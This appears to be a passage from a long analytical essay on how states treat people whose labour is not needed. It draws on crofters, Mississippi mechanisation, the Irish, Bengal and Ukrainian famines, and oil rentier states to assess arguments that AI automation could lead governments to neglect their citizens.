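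Crofters won protection only in the 1880s. They held rent strikes and occupied land, and the government sent marines to Skye. The franchise reform of 1884 then gave many of them the vote, and they elected several members of Parliament the following year. In 1886 Parliament gave them security of tenure and let a commission set fair rents. They gained this protection through protest and votes, long after they had lost their economic value to their landlords and without having regained it.

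### The cotton picker and hunger in Mississippi

Southern planters depended on Black labour for decades after slavery and tried hard to keep it. During the First World War, when northern factories were recruiting, southern police arrested labour agents and pulled Black travellers off trains.

The mechanical cotton picker ended this dependence. Nicholas Lemann describes in *The Promised Land* (1991) how the Hopson plantation in Mississippi demonstrated eight of the machines in October 1944, each doing the work of about fifty people. Picking a bale cost $5.26 by machine and $39.41 by hand. Machines harvested under a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by about 1970.

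Around five million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970. The mechanical cotton picker drove some of them out, but many left for better wages and to escape segregation before planters around them had bought one. In *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000), the historian Donald Holley argues that this loss of workers encouraged planters to mechanise. Those who stayed were losing their work just as the civil rights movement was bringing them closer to the vote. White leaders needed their labour less and now had a political reason to want them gone. In 1962 the segregationist Citizens' Councils offered Black families free one-way bus tickets to the North.

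That autumn, Leflore County in Mississippi stopped handing out the federal surplus food that about 22,000 people, most of them Black, relied on in winter. The county said it could not afford the distribution costs, but civil rights workers had just begun registering voters there, and they saw the decision as a punishment. The county supervisors were withholding food as a form of repression. Volunteers trucked in food from the North, and the county resumed distribution in the spring after pressure from Washington.

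Hunger got worse later in the decade. From February 1967, federal law required larger farms to pay at least a dollar an hour, and many planters replaced their remaining field hands with machines and weedkiller. Many counties were also switching from free food to food stamps, which at first cost at least $2 a month per person, more than people with no income could pay. Doctors who examined children in the Delta that spring told the Senate that the children were suffering from hunger and disease and, directly or indirectly, dying of them, but nobody established how many died.

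The national government eventually overruled the local elite. It cut the price of food stamps, and from 1971 the poorest families got them free. The number of Americans receiving them grew from under 3 million in 1969 to about 13 million in 1974. Migration had helped make this possible, because people who could not vote in Mississippi could do so once they moved to Chicago or Detroit. Alvaro Calderon, Vasiliki Fouka and Marco Tabellini found in 2023 that northern areas which received more Black migrants came to support civil rights more strongly and elected members of Congress who did too.

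### Willhelm's prediction

In the 1960s some writers expected machines to replace Black workers across the country, as they had in the cotton fields. James Boggs, a Detroit car worker and activist, warned in *The Negro and Cybernation* (1966) that computer-run factories were eliminating the jobs that employers had left to Black workers. In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), the sociologist Sidney Willhelm argued that white America had exploited Black people for their labour and that automation would make that labour unnecessary. He expected racism to remain, but without the economic interest that had restrained it. He compared Black Americans' prospects to the fate of American Indians, whose land whites had wanted but whose labour they had mostly done without. In 1986 he published an article titled *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America: A Prelude to Genocide?*

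Rubenstein (1984), in *Technology, Unemployment and Genocide*, defended Willhelm and the journalist Samuel Yette against the charge of paranoia. He wrote that they feared what might happen in a period of severe scarcity, since a prosperous country can deal with surplus people fairly easily. He thought leaders would be more tempted by war than by death camps, and suggested that the commanders of the First World War had sensed at some level that their soldiers were superfluous. This is hard to believe, because those governments were so short of men that they recruited women to keep the factories running.

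Willhelm was partly right about work. Patrick Bayer and Kerwin Charles (2018) compared the earnings of all Black and white men, including those without jobs. The gap at the median narrowed until the mid-1970s and then widened until it was as large as in 1950. Black men with degrees did much better, and many entered occupations that had been closed to their parents. But Black labour as a whole did not become useless, and about 20 million Black Americans had jobs in the early 2020s.

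He was mostly wrong about the politics. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent in 1964 to 60 per cent in 1967, following the Voting Rights Act. The Black poverty rate fell from 55 per cent in 1959 to 19 per cent in 2019, and Black life expectancy rose from 64 years in 1970 to 75 in 2019. The main federal cash programme for poor families grew from under a million families in 1960 to about three million in the early 1970s, although Congress replaced it in 1996 with one that had time limits and work requirements.

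The strongest evidence in his favour is imprisonment. State and federal prisons held about 200,000 people in 1970 and 1.6 million in 2009, and Black men were several times as likely as white men to be among them. Employers least wanted the work of Black men who had not finished high school, and Becky Pettit and Bruce Western (2004) estimated that nearly 60 per cent of those born in the late 1960s had been to prison by their early thirties. But loss of work was only one cause. Recorded violent crime more than quadrupled between 1960 and 1991, and James Forman's *Locking Up Our Own* (2017) shows that many Black voters and officials in Washington, DC, also wanted tougher enforcement. Black imprisonment rates have also fallen considerably since their peak, though the old factory jobs have not returned.

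The American record includes exclusion, repression and some neglect, but also much more support than Willhelm expected. It does not fully test his prediction, because most Black workers remained useful to employers and the country kept getting richer.

### Whether disorder brings relief

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Regulating the Poor* (1971) that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder, and cut it once order returns so that people have to take low-paid work. Their main American examples were the 1930s and the 1960s. Unemployment fell for most of the 1960s while the welfare rolls grew, so need alone cannot explain the growth. The rolls grew fastest in the years after riots in dozens of cities.

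The main criticism is that welfare may have grown at the time of the unrest for other reasons. Courts struck down rules that had kept eligible families off the rolls, the federal government paid more of the cost, and activists, including Piven and Cloward themselves, encouraged people to apply. Many historians also think the theory gives too little weight to reformers who simply wanted to reduce poverty. Richard Fording's studies of American states (1997 and 2001) support a narrower version of the theory. He found that welfare grew after Black unrest mainly where Black voters had some electoral power, and that states also responded to unrest by imprisoning more people.

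England after the Swing riots only partly fits Piven and Cloward's theory. Real relief spending per head was higher in the year to March 1831 than in 1826, as they would expect, but by 1836 it had fallen by a quarter. They could reply that the state had restored order by then. But the riots also helped persuade Parliament that relief was the problem, and the labourers had no votes with which to object. Disorder can win people support, but it seems to work much better when they also have votes or powerful allies.

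### Which exits would remain

Most people displaced in these cases survived because they could go somewhere else. By Rubenstein's figures, about 280,000 Europeans emigrated each year in the late 1870s, and two million did in 1910. He argued that surplus people could no longer do this, because no thinly defended continents remained for them to settle. The emigrants had often moved onto land that settlers had taken from others, so Europe's peaceful adjustment came partly through harm to people like the California Indians. Those who settled in cities mostly found employers who wanted their labour. Under full automation, no country would need immigrants as workers, so their welcome would depend on family ties, sympathy or money.

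Weavers' children found work in mills, and Mississippi field hands found it in Chicago's slaughterhouses and Detroit's car plants. Under full automation, new industries would by definition have no such jobs for displaced workers. Partial automation would leave some, perhaps a great many, but the dangerous case is every sector shedding workers at about the same time.

People can still vote when their labour is no longer needed. National governments gave the crofters and Black Mississippians protection after their landlords and employers had stopped needing them. Most citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, which English farm labourers lacked in 1834. If automation made nearly everyone redundant, the redundant would be a large majority of the electorate. But the crofters and field hands were small minorities in countries where most people still worked and paid taxes, so supporting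 them cost little and did not threaten anyone's control of the state. A majority living on income from machines it did not own would be asking for much more.

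## Letting people starve

People who lose their income can starve in a country that has enough food. The economist Amartya Sen based his account of famine on this point in *Poverty and famines* (1981), which examines how much food each group of people could get as well as the total supply. Sen defines a person's entitlement as everything they can legally obtain by growing food, selling goods or labour, or claiming relief. People starve when their entitlement doesn't include enough food.

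### Wages and rice in Bengal

About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1942–44, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024). Suppose a labourer there earns 4 rupees a week and his family needs at least 10 kilograms of rice a week to survive (both figures are invented). At 0.36 rupees a kilogram, close to the Calcutta wholesale price in December 1942, he can buy 11 kilograms. At 1 rupee, close to the price in August 1943, he can buy only 4.

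In general, a family with no savings or relief starves when

w × d / p < m,

where w is the daily wage, d is the number of days of paid work in a week, p is the price of a kilogram of rice, and m is the number of kilograms the family needs. Losing work therefore has the same effect as a rise in the price of food. If rice stays at 0.36 rupees but the labourer finds work on only two days out of six, he can buy less than 4 kilograms. If he finds no work at all, he cannot afford rice at any price.

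This explains why famine kills some groups and spares others nearby. *Poverty and Famines*, the London Review of Books' review of Sen's book, explains that a sharecropper receives part of the crop, so expensive rice does not reduce what he eats. Labourers paid in cash, fishermen and barbers have to buy their food, and in Bengal the price of rice rose much faster than the price of fish or haircuts. Calcutta's residents were fairly safe because many could buy subsidised food, and the authorities wanted to keep the city's war industries running. Most of those who died on its streets had come from the villages to look for food.

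Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. He argued that wartime spending and speculation pushed up food prices. Bowbrick (2020), in the very hostile *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, replies that economists and statisticians have repeatedly refuted this. Critics also ask how good wages for a few hundred thousand factory workers could have raised the price of grain for 50 million people.

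The dispute matters for relief because giving poor people money can save them if there is enough food, but in a real shortage money alone mostly raises the price, and somebody has to bring food in. Sen may well have been too confident about Bengal's harvest figures, but even in a shortage, the people who starve are those who can't pay for food.

Mass unemployment could kill people in the same way without anyone intending it. Employers would stop hiring, merchants would sell to whoever could pay, and whether the unemployed starved would depend on whether someone paid for relief. Machines might make food very cheap, which would make relief cheap too, but people with no income would still need it.

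### Ireland, 1845–1852

Many poor Irish families worked for a farmer in return for a plot to grow potatoes on. When blight destroyed the crop from 1845 onwards, they could not earn enough to replace it with other food. The historian Peter Gray writes in *The triumph of dogma ideology and famine relief* that more than a million people died in five years, from a population of a little over eight million. Ireland Calling's *The Great Famine in Ireland* reports that another million emigrated.

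The British government tried several kinds of relief. Robert Peel's Conservative ministry imported maize and began public works, and few people died in the first year. Lord John Russell's Whigs, who took over in mid-1846, left the food trade to merchants and relied on public works. These employed about 700,000 people in March 1847, but the wages often bought too little food at that winter's prices. The government then switched to giving out free soup. By July it was feeding about three million people a day, and deaths fell.

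The British government closed the soup kitchens in the autumn of 1847. An act passed that June had moved the main cost of relief to Irish property owners, which Celtic Life International's *Ireland's Great Hunger* calls a potentially ruinous liability. The act's "Gregory clause" denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so hungry families had to choose between their land and food. Landlords also had to pay the poor tax on their smallest tenants' holdings, which gave them a reason to evict those tenants. The police, who kept no count before 1849, recorded about 250,000 people permanently evicted between 1849 and 1854.

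Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who supervised relief, wanted to make Ireland financially self-sufficient. He and many ministers believed that free food made people dependent, and that Irish landlords had caused the poverty and should pay to relieve it. Trevelyan wrote in 1848 that "a direct stroke of an all-wise and all-merciful Providence" had exposed the root of Ireland's social evils. Some officials thought Ireland had too many people. According to a second-hand account, the economist Nassau Senior feared that the famine would kill only a million, too few to do much good.

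Historians disagree about how to judge the government's response. The nationalist John Mitchel accused the government of creating the famine, and in the 1960s the English historian A. J. P. Taylor reviewed a book on it under the title "Genocide". According to History Ireland's *The Great Famine and its interpreters, old and new*, other reviewers compared Trevelyan's conduct to Hitler's "final solution". Gray puts more weight on ideology, which determined what kinds of relief ministers thought acceptable. The historian Williams, whose book is reviewed in The Irish Catholic's *The Irish Famine*, calls the famine a failure of public policy, not genocide. He thinks the government was wrong to put protecting British taxpayers first, but that some death and emigration among the Irish poor were unavoidable.

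The soup kitchens are strong evidence against a plan to exterminate the Irish, because a government that wanted them dead would not have fed three million of them. They are also the best evidence of neglect, because they show that the state could keep people alive and then stopped doing so. The Treasury spent roughly £8 million on relief, part of it originally as loans, whereas Parliament had granted £20 million in the 1830s to compensate slave owners for the loss of their slaves.

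Blight returned in 1879, but far fewer people died than in the famine that began in 1845. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *Great Famine Ireland* credits the Land League, whose members boycotted landlords and physically blocked evictions. The crop failure was also smaller, and the poor depended less on potatoes.

### Ukraine, 1932–33

The Soviet government needed its peasants far more than Irish landlords needed theirs. It used their grain to feed the growing cities and to pay for imported machinery, and it needed them to produce the next harvest. Yet the World Peace Foundation estimates that famine killed three million people in Ukraine in the early 1930s, and 1.5 million each in Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

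In Sen's account, farmers who grow their own food are normally among the people safest from famine, but the Soviet state forced its farmers into collective farms and took the grain. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) found in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* that Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to avoid famine. Across Soviet regions, deaths in 1933 were unrelated to how productive farming was, but they increased with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the population, even outside Ukraine. The state planned to take more grain where more Ukrainians lived, and did take more. Restrictions on migration raised the death toll.

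The researchers' earlier drafts suggest a motive. Regions with more Ukrainians had resisted collectivisation more, and one abstract of *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* concludes that the evidence fits an attempt to control grain production better than an intent to exterminate Ukrainians. Another version reports that deaths and grain seizures in Ukrainian regions were higher where peasants had resisted, but also where loyalty to the regime was stronger. Punishment alone does not explain the link with loyalty. Perhaps loyal officials collected grain more zealously.

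Collectivisation itself also increased deaths. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* reports that Naumenko compared Ukrainian districts with similar climates, past productivity and 1932 weather, and found more deaths in the more collectivised ones. Weather did not predict the fall in the harvest. The state could take grain more easily from a collective farm than from thousands of separate households.

Whether this was genocide depends on intent towards Ukrainians as a group. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines where genocide was the main trigger* (2025) notes that most scholars now think it was. Either way, it was mass killing, because officials seized food from people they knew to be starving and stopped them from leaving to find more. The government needed the peasants' labour, but that did not protect them, because it wanted their grain immediately and feared their resistance.

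### How many famine deaths were deliberate

The political scientist Alex de Waal leads the World Peace Foundation's research on "great famines", which each killed at least 100,000 people. The foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that they have killed about 140 million people since 1870, fewer than nine million of them after 1970. De Waal's *Who is the World's Greatest Famine Criminal?* attributes 53 million deaths to famines that five rulers caused deliberately. The table combines these figures with the foundation's estimates for individual famines.

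| Famines | Deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All great famines since 1870 | 140 million | 100% |
| Made deliberately by Mao, Hitler, Stalin, Leopold II or Pol Pot | 53 million | 38% |
| Mao's famine of 1958–62 alone | 36 million | 26% |
| The other four rulers' famines | 17 million | 12% |
| India's two worst, 1876–78 and 1896–97 | 11.6 million | 8% |

"Deliberately" is a broad word here. De Waal writes that Mao's famine "wasn't organized with the aim of killing, at least not at scale". Mao's officials collected grain for the state and kept collecting it as villagers starved. Most of those 36 million deaths probably count as mass killing if taking food from people known to be starving is enough, but few do if the rulers must have wanted the deaths. Including or excluding these deaths changes the total for deliberate killing more than the same choice would for any other famine.

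The foundation also classifies famines by the legal scholar David Marcus's four degrees of responsibility. In the first, a government uses hunger to exterminate people. In the second, it recklessly continues policies it knows are causing famine. The third is indifference, and the fourth is incapacity. *Famine Crimes in World War Two* reports that the foundation puts only eight of its 89 famines in the first category, but these include some of the worst, such as those caused by Germany's plan to starve Soviet cities.

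There is no separate total for deaths from neglect. The foundation attributes India's two worst famines to drought, colonial exploitation and absent or inadequate relief. Those famines killed 11.6 million people, compared with the 17 million deaths that de Waal attributes to Hitler, Stalin, Leopold and Pol Pot together. Indifference has therefore led to deaths on a scale comparable to extermination by hunger.

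All these numbers are rough. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) calls their list a catalogue rather than a dataset because the original estimates used such different methods. The foundation's 2024 table gives 4.7 million deaths for Leopold's Congo, while de Waal's ranking gives 1.3 million.

The famines in China and Ukraine fit poorly with the idea that useful people are safe, because the governments wanted the peasants' grain and took too much of it. A fully automated state would have no reason to seize peasants' grain, so automation would remove the motive behind some of the deadliest famines on record, but it would also make neglect more likely.

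Neglected people sometimes survive better than outsiders expect. In *Mass Starvation*, de Waal recalls that journalists predicted two million deaths in Darfur, in western Sudan, after the harvest failed in the mid-1980s. He estimated that 105,000 people died, and the toll was lower than predicted partly because people were good at finding ways to cope. In 1988, militiamen on Darfur's southern borderlands confined displaced southern Sudanese to camps, stopped them from gathering wild food or working for money, and blocked relief trains. Death rates in the camps peaked at a hundred times the worst rate in Darfur during the earlier drought. The death toll from neglect therefore depends on what people can still do for themselves.

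A country's wealth may not protect its people from famine if few of them share in it. De Waal, in *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines*, finds that every famine set off by a natural calamity struck a country with an income below $1,100 per head, in 2011 dollars. But this pattern rests on 16 famines, and income per head is an average. In the past, countries mostly rose above that level as their people earned more. If machines produced the income and a few owners kept it, the average could be very high while most people had nothing.

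### Democracy and its exceptions

Sen claimed in 1999 that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine. A free press tells the government that people are starving, and ministers who ignore it may lose the next election. India's history fits his claim fairly well, with many famines under British rule and far fewer after independence in 1947.

In the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, an elected government was slow to act even though newspapers had reported the food crisis. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* says Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer explain this by the small number of people affected and their low political weight. Their statistical work on 130 developing countries suggests that democracies act more decisively when a larger share of the population is in danger. If this theory is right, mass unemployment would be less dangerous for a majority that can vote than for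 a small, unpopular minority.

Malawi had a famine in 2002 despite a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. Rubin (2008) blames worsening relations with foreign donors, on whom the weak government depended, in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*. The World Peace Foundation counts 3,000 deaths there and 40,000 in Niger, another electoral democracy, in 2005. Both tolls are far below its threshold for a great famine, so they weaken Sen's absolute claim more than the general pattern.

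Ireland and Bengal show that it matters who can vote. Newspapers reported both famines, and the governments in London answered to an elected parliament. But hardly any of the starving Irish could vote, and Bengalis had no vote in British elections. De Waal also doubts that elections are enough. In *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine* (2000), he argues that people need political coalitions that can hold a government to an "anti-famine political contract".

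### War and aid cuts since 2025

Recent famines have nearly all involved war. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* finds that about one war in ten leads to a great famine, and that North Korea in the 1990s was the last country at peace to have one. GMA News' *War, drought, aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026, global report says* reports that experts declared famines in Gaza and Sudan in 2025. In May 2026, about 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in every five, were acutely short of food, and the World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) lists restricted access for aid workers among the causes.

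Donors have been cutting aid at the same time. In June 2026, United Nations agencies expected hunger to worsen in 13 places, 12 of them affected by conflict. *Worsening hunger could push millions closer to famine in 13 global hotspots* (Global Issues, 2026), which reported the forecast, also mentions shrinking aid budgets. By late November the number of places had risen to 16 (Schoenthaler, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, 2026). Nobody can yet say how many deaths the cuts have caused, because war causes so much of the harm in the same places.

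Aid recipients are in much the same position as people living on an income they have no power to secure. Donor governments seldom need recipients' work, and recipients cannot vote those governments out. Rich countries have still given aid for decades, which is evidence that people support strangers who are of no use to them. But these countries have given well under 1 per cent of their income, and they could cut even that without the recipients' consent.

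## States that live on oil and do not need their citizens' work

Citizens of some oil states also live largely on money that their own work does not produce, but it comes from their own government rather than foreign donors. In 1970 the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy called such countries rentier states, meaning states that receive large payments from abroad, as Iran did for its oil. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy noticed that a government that can finance itself without taxing its citizens is freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened this to "no representation without taxation".

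These states are the closest existing parallel to an automated economy, because producing oil takes few workers and the money goes to whoever controls the oil fields. If AI and robots did most of the work, their owners and the governments that taxed them would be in a similar position.

### From oil to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse" (2025) starts from this comparison. In their account, governments and companies invest in people because their work brings in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that needs skilled taxpayers therefore builds schools, roads and decent courts.

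If AI does people's work more cheaply, companies stop hiring, and governments live on taxes from AI firms and their business customers. Governments then earn a return on spending on computing but not on schools. People without incomes also find it harder to make demands, which weakens the second reason for investing in them. Drago and Laine think this can be prevented, but that AI would be worse than oil in one way. Petrostates have some reason to develop their citizens' skills because oil runs out or loses its buyers, and AI would not give states that reason.

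Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument about states. They think that elections are only part of what makes governments serve people, and that the need for people's cooperation may matter more. It works in three main ways, each of which AI could weaken:

- Taxes: governments need productive citizens to tax, but AI could produce most of the taxable income.
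- Security: soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a government fall, but automated forces would need fewer of them.
- Law: people write, interpret and enforce laws with some discretion, but AI could take over much of this and make the law too complicated for most people to follow.

Governments would automate these functions to save money, gain more control and keep rival states from getting ahead, without anyone having to plan a seizure of power. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, services improve and crime falls. People still vote, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and draft the laws, and protest no longer worries anyone. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a nuisance or a security risk, and they struggle to keep even basic freedoms. In their view, paying everyone out of AI profits would not solve the problem,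 because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

The weakest step in both arguments is the inference that a government with less reason to look after people will stop doing so. Rentier states are the main evidence for this step, and they differ enormously in how well they look after their people.

### How people live in six oil states

The table gives rounded figures for 2023, based on data from the World Bank, the United Nations and Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 100.

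| Country | GDP per head | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Freedom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $88,000 | 2 | 98 |
| Kuwait | $34,000 | 9 | 38 |
| Saudi Arabia | $32,000 | 6 | 8 |
| Oman | $21,000 | 10 | 24 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | 70 | 5 |
| Angola | $2,300 | 65 | 28 |

Child survival in these states does not rise with political freedom. Saudi Arabia is among the least free countries in the world, but an Angolan child is roughly ten times as likely as a Saudi child to die before age five. Equatorial Guinea has a slightly higher rate of child deaths than Angola, although its income per head is three times as high.

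The most useful comparison is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s (Eibl and Hertog 2023, *From Rents to Welfare*). In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Equatorial Guinea has roughly 50,000 births a year, so about 3,000 fewer children would now die there annually if it had Oman's death rate. Malaria and a worse starting position account for some of the difference, but much of it is due to neglect.

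*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, misses this variation. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil, and says that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. A United Nations commission estimated in 2023 that about one in seven Saudi citizens and one in ten Omanis were poor by national standards, which set the poverty line well above abject poverty. Oman's child death rate could hardly have fallen so far if most families had been destitute.

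The claim was roughly true of Venezuela for a few years. A survey by Venezuelan universities put about three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty in 2021 and about half in 2023. But poverty had fallen during the oil boom of the 2000s, and extreme poverty spread after oil output and the rest of the economy collapsed. The government had less oil money in those years, so Venezuela is a poor example of rulers growing rich while ignoring their people.

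State violence varies as much among these states as child mortality does. Norway has executed nobody since 1948. Saudi Arabia executed at least 345 people in 2024, by Amnesty International's count. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Saudi border guards had killed hundreds of Ethiopian migrants crossing from Yemen, but the Saudi government denied it. Police in Equatorial Guinea torture and jail opponents, but the worst killings there took place in the 1970s, before the country had any oil income. Angola's government was already selling oil when it killed thousands of suspected opponents after a failed coup in 1977, and it used oil money to fight a civil war until 2002.

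An oil state can treat two groups in opposite ways. Iraq spent heavily on schools and hospitals in the 1970s, but in 1988 its army killed at least 50,000 Kurds, most of them civilians, in what it called the Anfal campaign.

### Why some rulers pay

Eibl and Hertog expect oil rulers to neglect their people unless something frightens them. Sultan Said of Oman neglected his people in the 1960s, while oil income was growing. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated the people.

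Marxist rebels in Dhofar, in southern Oman, wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and in 1970 a second movement attacked targets near the capital. The sultan's son Qaboos and his British backers thought that only development could prevent a revolution, so they removed the sultan that July. Government spending had more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. There was enough oil money for Qaboos to spend more on the army as well, and he had defeated the rebels by 1976.

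To see whether this happens elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog compared countries where a large movement threatened the regime with similar countries that had no such movement. In threatened oil states, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years, and health and education became less unequal. The results for primary schools were mixed. Threats had no consistent effect in countries without oil, where rulers could less easily afford both soldiers and schools. They also had none where rebels wanted to secede rather than take over the central government, because public services do little to satisfy people who want their own state. Movements don't arise at random, so the comparison cannot fully isolate their effect, but the British records from Oman show rulers reasoning that public services would help counter such a threat.

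In the formal model of mass killing discussed earlier, the people in greatest danger are those whose work rulers do not need but who can revolt, yet in Oman the threat of revolt led the government to provide schools. The model leaves out that spending on people may make them less willing to rebel, and it assumes that rulers can kill a whole group. Qaboos could not have killed everyone who might sympathise with a revolution, because they made up much of the country. Iraq's Kurds were a minority in one region, and many of them wanted autonomy, so the government had less hope of winning them over with spending and could attack them without attacking the rest of the population.

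The number of citizens matters too. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, put oil and gas rents in 2014 at over $30,000 per head in Qatar. A ruler with that much can give everyone $10,000 and keep two-thirds, while one with $300 per head could hand over all of it and people would still get less than a dollar a day. Cammett and colleagues argue that rulers share rents among groups in proportion to the trouble each could cause, and that citizens who already receive a lot have little to gain from a risky rebellion. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, argue that sharing much of the oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a little can trigger it.

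Gulf rulers also have reasons to pay their citizens that are harder to measure. They share tribes and a religion with many citizens, and people expect a sheikh to be generous. Relatives expect his help whether or not they are useful to him, and a ruler who let citizens go hungry would lose respect within his own family. But the states with the closest ties also have the fewest citizens and the most money per citizen, so nobody can say how much the ties contribute to the payments.

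Rules that existed before the oil are easier to identify as a cause in some countries. Norway had been a democracy for generations, with honest courts and strong unions, when companies found oil in the North Sea in 1969. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports an estimate of how institutions change the effect of resources on economic growth. With institutional quality Q running from 0 to 1, the effect is

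−14.34 + 15.40 × Q,

multiplied by resource exports as a share of GDP. If these exports are a fifth of GDP and Q is 0.5, growth is about 1.3 percentage points a year lower than it would be without them. The loss disappears only when Q exceeds 0.93, as it did in 15 of the 87 countries. Norway may differ from Nigeria in many other ways that the estimate does not capture, and growth is not the same as welfare. Still, few countries seem to have had institutions good enough to avoid the problem.

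### Citizens and workers in Kuwait and the Emirates

The political scientist Michael Herb describes the labour markets of the richest Gulf states, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, in *The Wages of Oil* (2014). Most employed citizens work for the government, which sets their high wages largely by decree. They also get free health care, free education through university, marriage grants, cheap utilities and help with housing. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies, at market wages.

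Herb compares Kuwait, which had a powerful elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, with the Emirates, which have only a weak advisory council. He traces Kuwait's parliament to 1961, when Iraq claimed the country and the emir wanted his subjects' loyalty. Kuwaiti voters used the parliament to demand public jobs and higher benefits. They had little interest in helping private business, which neither employed them nor paid much tax. In the Emirates, the ruling families own a great deal of land and many businesses, and they pursued growth by bringing in so many foreigners that citizens became about a tenth of the population.

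Yet the Emirati rulers also pay their citizens generously. So rulers may support their citizens without a parliament, at least where citizens are few and oil is plentiful. A parliament does give citizens a say in what the country does with its money, and some protection if the ruler changes his mind.

Foreign workers are in the opposite position, because their labour is needed but their right to stay is insecure. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), and would stop functioning without the other three million. But a foreigner's right to stay usually depends on an employer, who can easily find a replacement abroad. Governments can also force out whole communities. After Yemen declined to support the war against Iraq in 1990, Saudi Arabia changed its residence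 rules and forced out some 800,000 Yemenis. Kuwait's Palestinian population fell from about 400,000 before the Iraqi invasion to a few tens of thousands soon afterwards. Many fled, and the government drove out most of the rest, blaming them for their leaders' support of Iraq.

In the Gulf states, legal status protects people far more than usefulness does. These states look after their citizens, though they could mostly do without their work, and expel foreigners whose work they need. This is close to the reverse of what the three-step argument predicts.

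But the government decides who has that status. Kuwait has about 100,000 stateless residents whose families never obtained nationality after independence, though many belong to the same tribes as citizens. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament, and the government has since taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, including many women who had acquired it by marrying Kuwaitis. In August 2026 it approved changes that would remove naturalised citizens' political rights and widen the grounds for revocation, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). Even a billionaire was among the 415 people who lost citizenship in a later round, which The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reported that October. This exclusion suggests that a state which lives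 on rents may find it easier to support fewer people than to cut everyone's benefits.

### Whether oil harms democracy

If living on rents makes governments less answerable to their people, oil states should be less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic.

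Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries with one another confuses the effects of oil with those of every other difference between, say, Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They instead followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources.

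Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and began to receive the profits themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per head are counted as oil producers.

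Researchers now disagree about where and when oil has this effect. Smith and Waldner think the harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Without oil and British protection, larger neighbours might have absorbed some of these states, so counting them as ordinary cases exaggerates oil's effect elsewhere. They also suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies survive. The economist Traviss Cassidy used geology to isolate the effect of having oil in the ground, and concluded in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* that oil impedes democracy but also makes countries richer. He found no evidence that it leads to more civil conflict, coup attempts or political purges.

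The newest case is Guyana, where oil production began in 2019. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) blame the country's recent democratic troubles on ethnic rivalry and winner-take-all elections, both of which long predate the oil. The government tried and failed to stay in power after losing an election in 2020, when oil production had barely begun.

The best-supported claim is that oil income has helped existing dictatorships survive since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. This is mildly reassuring for countries that are already democratic when automation arrives, but no established democracy has ever lived almost entirely on rents.

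### How far the comparison with AI holds

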